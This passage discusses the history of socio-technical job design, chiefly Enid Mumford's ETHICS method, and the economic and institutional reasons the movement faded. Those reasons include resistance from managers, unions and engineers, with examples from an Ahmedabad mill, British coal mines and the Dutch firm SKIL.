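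Her explanation is mostly economic. Industry was expanding in the 1970s, and firms had reason to offer better jobs because they feared losing workers they couldn't easily replace. In the 1980s recession ended the labour shortages, and companies turned to cutting costs and staff. Many car plants adopted lean production, which kept some teamwork but standardised the work and made it faster and more stressful. The movement also made mistakes. The international council that had spread its ideas resigned at the start of the decade to make way for younger people, but hadn't prepared any to take over.

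Some of this history supports the objection that managers hold the power. In a cotton mill in Ahmedabad, India, groups of workers took charge of groups of looms, and productivity rose. But by 1963, when a Tavistock researcher visited, the old methods had returned because a new management was reluctant to give up power. Mumford observed that organisations often stop an innovation once it is successful enough to threaten existing authority.

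Unions and technical staff, as well as managers, were obstacles. In British coal mines, teams that partly managed themselves worked well on experimental coal faces, but the union objected because the teams conflicted with how it negotiated wages. French unions suspected that job redesign was another way to exploit workers. In Norway, engineers and technologists saw some of the changes as a threat to their position, which suggests that designers have some power to protect.

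Leitch and Warren report similar complaints about ETHICS itself. Critics said that unskilled users can't design, that the method is slow and costly, and that it takes away managers' right to manage. The clerks at Turners are a good counterexample to the first complaint. Mumford addressed the slowness with a shorter version, QUICKethics, which she used at SKIL, a Dutch power tool maker. It needed one questionnaire and two days of group discussion. All nine participants were managers, so the people who would have been operating units in Boguslaw's sense took no part.

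Mumford thought the most valuable thing left was the principle that employees' needs deserve as high a priority as those of the non-human parts of a system. She expected a few enlightened firms to follow it and most to keep focusing on their profits and share prices. She thought that if humane work did spread, it would be because companies again had to compete for skilled people, not for ethical reasons alone.
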